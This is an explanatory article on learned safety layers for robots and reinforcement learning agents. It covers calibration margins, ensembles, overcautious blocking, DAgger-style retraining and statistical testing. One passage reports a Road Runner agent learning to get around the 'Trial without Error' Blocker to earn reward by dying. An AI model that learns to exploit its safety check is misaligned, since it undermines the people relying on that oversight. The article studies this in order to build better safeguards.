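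The safety layer has to be most precise in states where it has hardly any training data. These states are much more common in use than in training, so the density ratio between the two is large there. Dalal and colleagues gained nothing from training their model further on data from later in learning, but they used a small room that their random starts had already covered.

### When a larger margin brought more crashes

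Changing the layer's threshold also changes where the robot goes and which policy is in control when it gets there. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, observed this in a driving simulation where a car had to pass the vehicle ahead without hitting it, hitting an oncoming vehicle or leaving the road. The task controller drove forward and ignored the other vehicles. Without the safety layer, it committed a violation in 46 percent of 50 trials.

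The researchers trained five safety layers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had a recovery policy and a value function, which estimates how close the car will come to failure if the recovery policy drives from the current state onward. A value of zero or less means failure. Under the ordinary rule, the recovery policy takes control when the predicted value of the next state is zero or less.

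A learned value can be too high, so Tabbara and colleagues added a margin using conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases the margin on a model's measured errors. They took 10,000 states from recorded drives, let the recovery policy drive from each one, and measured how far the value function had overestimated the result. Then they chose a margin q large enough to cover 94 percent of these errors. The recovery policy now takes over as soon as the predicted value falls to q.

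| Layer | Margin q | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |

The layers with larger margins had more violations. Tabbara and colleagues also varied the share of errors that the margin had to cover, but more cautious settings did not reliably reduce violations. They give two likely reasons. One is chance, because 50 trials is a small sample. The other is that the recovery policy learned from drives in which it took over only when the task controller was about to make a crash unavoidable. With a large margin, it takes over while other vehicles and the road's edges are still far away. It had seen few such states in training, so its actions there could be unpredictable and sometimes unsafe.

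The table also fits a simpler explanation. A large q means that the value function predicted much better results than its recovery policy achieved, so layer 2 may just have had the worst recovery policy of the five. Testing each layer with several fixed margins, over many more trials, would help show which explanation is right. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training on drives collected with several different thresholds, so that the recovery policy learns from both early and late takeovers.

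### What the ensemble and the guarantees added

Tabbara and colleagues then combined the five layers. The ensemble lets the task controller's action through if at least one layer's value is above zero after subtracting that layer's margin. Otherwise, the recovery policy with the highest such value takes over. A single optimistic layer can therefore approve an action, but the margins reduce this risk because they are larger for layers that overestimated more during calibration.

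The ensemble had violations in 4 percent of trials when it chose a recovery policy at every step, and in 6 percent when it kept the same one until the danger had passed. The average for the individual layers was about 8 percent. Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching its best member, but layer 3 alone had violations in only 2 percent of trials, which over 50 trials is one crash fewer than the ensemble's 4 percent. The ensemble's main benefit was protection against a training run that happened to produce a poor layer. With just layers 1 and 2, its rate was 12 percent, between their separate rates of 8 and 22 percent.

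The first of conformal prediction's two guarantees is that, for a new state, the recovery policy will do at least as well as the value minus the margin with a probability of at least 94 percent. This depends on new states resembling the calibration states, but the calibration drives used the old threshold, and the new one sends the car to different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this. The guarantee also covers only a single state, so it gives little assurance about a drive of up to 200 steps.

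The second guarantee avoids the problem by testing the finished system with its final threshold. If N drives from randomly chosen starting situations include k with a violation, the probability of a safe drive follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The ensemble had violations in two of 50 drives, which gives an average probability of 94 percent and 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 12 percent. That limit is about three times the measured rate of 4 percent. The guarantee holds only for starting situations like those in the test.

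### Blocked actions leave no evidence

Suppose the wheeled robot crashed twice while turning right near its charging dock because a cable lay on the floor. Someone has since removed the cable, but the layer still predicts a crash and steers left whenever the task policy proposes a right turn there. After 1,000 more episodes, the log contains many left turns near the dock and no right turns, so retraining on it provides no basis for changing the estimate.

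When the layer wrongly allows an action, the resulting crash is logged and raises the estimated risk, but a wrongly blocked action is never tried, so no new data can lower its estimate. Repeated retraining can therefore make a layer more cautious without making it more accurate. Suppose a layer blocks any action with an estimated risk above 30 percent and bases each estimate on five recorded attempts. An action with a true risk of 10 percent should pass, but there is an 8 percent chance that two or more of the five attempts failed. The estimate is then at least 40 percent, and the layer blocks the action permanently. An action with a true risk of 50 percent has a 19 percent chance of passing at first, but the robot then keeps taking it, and the failures soon correct the estimate.

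In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) observed a similar trap in an agent without a safety layer. The agent had to cross a small grid-world island, and stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. After some early failures, it assigned low values to every state and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It rarely explored further, so it didn't gain the experience to correct those values. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

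In a simulator, the simplest way to find actions the layer blocked wrongly is to restore the recorded state, carry out the blocked action and check whether the recovery policy can still keep the robot safe. On a real robot, a person can review the blocked actions and label those that look harmless. The layer can also run without intervening, recording what it would have blocked while a supervisor guards the robot. This shows the consequences of those actions, but the robot visits the states it would reach without a layer, so tests with the layer on are still needed.

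### A blocker trained on an early agent

An early experiment tested what happens when a fixed layer guards a policy that keeps learning. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a beginner agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

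Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose which events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. In each case, a player can avoid the catastrophe by acting just before it happens, so the person watching only had to recognise immediate danger.

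In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with the safety layer learned to play well and had no catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked with agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A safety layer can therefore keep working after a large change in the policy when the danger is simple to recognise.

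Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and earns more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to catch it. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because that position looked different from the others.

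This kind of shift is worse than ordinary drift because a policy that earns reward from the layer's mistakes will learn to trigger them. An error that affects one state in 10,000 in the test data can then become common. Measuring the error on data from an early policy won't predict this increase.

The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting labels in the original 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The new Blocker still didn't prevent every death, but average deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The repair didn't require examples from the later agent, so at least part of the failure came from bad labels that the early agent had not exposed.

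They also tested whether a trained agent could do without the layer. In Pong, the agent kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100 episodes after it had mastered the game. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as learning continued. When the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action, the attempts stopped. The agent had been forgetting what it had learned about the danger, so a policy that is still learning may need its layer permanently.

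Repeated labelling becomes expensive as the policy improves. Saunders and colleagues calculate the person's time as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. One proposal is for the person to watch only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. Another is for the algorithm to block any action that may lead somewhere new and for a person to judge it later, which would also correct some wrong blocks.

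### Collect, relabel and retrain

Saunders and colleagues propose further labelling phases as the agent's behaviour changes. The idea of asking for labels on the states the learner itself visits comes from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed DAgger for policies that imitate an expert (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010).

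An imitator with error rate ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. Its first mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and it may then be wrong at every remaining step. If its error rate is ε on the states it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the two limits are 40 and 0.2.

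DAgger gets from the first situation to the second by repeatedly running the current policy, asking the expert what it would have done in each state visited, adding the answers to all earlier data and training a new policy. Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Adding more laps driven by the expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell off after 15.

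A safety layer can use the same cycle, but it needs a different kind of label:

1. Run the current task policy with the current layer on. Record each state, the proposed action, the executed action and the result.
2. Label the proposed actions, including the blocked ones, by whether the recovery policy could still have kept the robot safe afterwards. A simulator or a person can supply the answer.
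3. Add the new records to the old ones and retrain the layer.
4. Set the threshold again using held-out rollouts, then repeat the cycle with the new layer and the latest task policy.

Without step 2, the cycle would correct only wrong passes, because the new records would contain the results of executed actions and nothing about blocked ones.

The DAgger bound doesn't transfer directly to this cycle, because the task policy may be changing at the same time as the layer. The bound also offers no improvement when u is about as large as T, which happens when a mistake can't be undone. Wrongly passing an action that makes a crash unavoidable is such a mistake, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator or with a generous safety margin.

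Early rounds can also fill the dataset with repetitive records. When Ross and colleagues applied DAgger to a Super Mario game, the first policies often got stuck against an obstacle and produced many records of Mario standing in the same place. Letting the expert control part of the early rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of about 4,250. A robot with an overcautious safety layer can get stuck in the same way, and thousands of records of it at one spot add little useful data.

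Later methods change who decides when to intervene. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets a human supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger decides based on how novel and risky the situation is. *UniIntervene++* trains an agent to choose both the timing and the corrective action, with a person as backup.

The collector can also choose where each round begins. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one lenient. A neural network generates states between the two boundaries, where the policy's safety is uncertain, and the policy trains from those states. Prashant and Easwaran report that this narrows the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the violation rate more effectively than random disturbances or ordinary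 exploration. They use the states to improve the task policy, but they would also be good starting points for collecting a safety layer's training data.

### How long to keep old data

DAgger keeps the data from every round of training. This works when an expert provides the labels, because they stay correct as the learner changes. But labels based on what happened later in an episode can go out of date. For example, if an early policy usually hit a wall within 30 steps of leaving the middle of the room, most of its labels will put the middle about 30 steps from failure. A safety layer trained on those labels will be too cautious about a policy that now drives well.

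Mani and colleagues use labels of this kind to train a network that estimates how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent receives this estimate as an extra input. The current policy's rollouts may cover only a narrow part of the state space, so the researchers also train the network on rollouts from earlier policies. For learning algorithms that normally discard old data, they keep past rollouts in a separate buffer and drop those from older policies. The buffer therefore holds recent rollouts with some variety, but few labels from policies that behaved very differently.

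On four simulated tasks, including driving and turning a pen in a robot hand, agents with this input had fewer failures and learned faster than the same algorithms without it. These results are for the whole method, which informs the policy rather than overriding it.

If the safety layer cuts violations to one in 100,000 steps, a buffer of the most recent million steps contains only about ten. It is safer to store past violations separately and relabel the steps before them using the current recovery policy. A dynamics model can use every recorded transition, because single transitions stay valid until the robot or its surroundings change.

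### The task policy needs new data too

The layer's corrections can also leave the task policy unable to finish its job. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a real robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The safety filter calculated the distance between simple shapes around the gripper and the obstacle, and was not learned.

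Each model was trained on 200 demonstrations per task. In one dataset, the arm always took the direct path. In the other two, 150 of the demonstrations either followed varied paths with no obstacle or went around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 attempts that succeeded without a collision.

| Model and task | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths round obstacles, filter |
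|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With the filter on, the arm never hit the obstacle. But the filter pushed it off the direct path into positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered, and the policy often couldn't finish the task from there. Varied demonstrations fixed much of this problem, even though they included no examples of obstacles or of the filter at work. The filter was still needed, because without it the π0.5 model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 percent of attempts at the sponge task, and in 50 percent when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

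Huang and colleagues also prove a result about coverage. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p_new the distribution in the added ones, and p_S the distribution the robot visits with the filter on. If a share β of the data is new, then

distance(mixture, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) distance(p₀, p_S) + β distance(p_new, p_S).

This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for those that don't overlap. If the direct demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from the data encountered in use and the new data are at 0.8, a combined dataset that is three-quarters new is at a distance of at most 1.0. Adding new data therefore improves coverage whenever they are closer than the old data to what is encountered in use.

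The result also holds for a safety layer's training data, since it makes no assumption about what the data will train. However, the collector can't use it to determine which data are closer to p_S, because nobody knows p_S before the layer runs. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, although it changes whenever the task policy or the layer does. The experiments are more useful here, because they give evidence that demonstrating several different routes around obstacles can help even when the collector doesn't know where the obstacles will be.

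### Checking the layer in use

The first check is to measure the error separately for each source of data. Suppose the layer is wrong on 1 percent of 90,000 random test records and on 15 percent of 10,000 test records collected while it was running. The overall error is 2.4 percent, which hides the much higher error rate in the states that matter most.

Another check is to train several networks and record how often they disagree. If they disagree on 1 percent of steps in the test data but on 10 percent after a new task policy is deployed, the robot is probably visiting unfamiliar states, which are good candidates for the next round of labels. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks can share a mistake. Comparing how well each separately trained layer performs when it controls the robot is also useful, since the five on the simulated road had the same design but violation rates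 ranging from 2 to 22 percent.

Tests should also include layouts that the robot never saw in training. Cinun and Hu (2026) did this in *SAFTER* with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Their filter uses laser distance readings to calculate whether the robot could still stop safely. They compared it with three other methods on the training maps and on three new maps with progressively larger changes. The table gives each method's success rate with its filter on.

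| Method | Training maps | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% |
| CBF-CF | 90.1% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

SEA-Nav came second on the training maps but failed every time on the most altered map, so a ranking from familiar layouts can be badly wrong. SAFTER did best of these four on every map, but its success rate fell by 38 percentage points between the training maps and the most altered one. Its filter is a formula, so none of this drop comes from gaps in a filter's training data. A learned layer could also lose accuracy on new maps, making the drop larger. A slower variant of SAFTER's filter, which uses a numerical solver, had a higher average on two of the three new maps. On two real layouts, SAFTER succeeded in 73 and 77 percent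 of 30 trials each.

A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 0.05 when pn ≈ 3, so n episodes without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 episodes. The Beta distribution that Tabbara and colleagues use gives the same limit when there are no failures. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

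The episodes must be independent and resemble those in use. Steps within an episode don't count as separate trials, and neither do repeated episodes in the same layout if the aim is to predict how the robot will do in new layouts. If a robot completes 1,000 episodes without a failure, 200 in each of five layouts, that counts as only five trials, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 45 percent on the share of layouts in which it would fail. The count also restarts whenever someone retrains the task policy or the layer, because the earlier episodes tested a different system.
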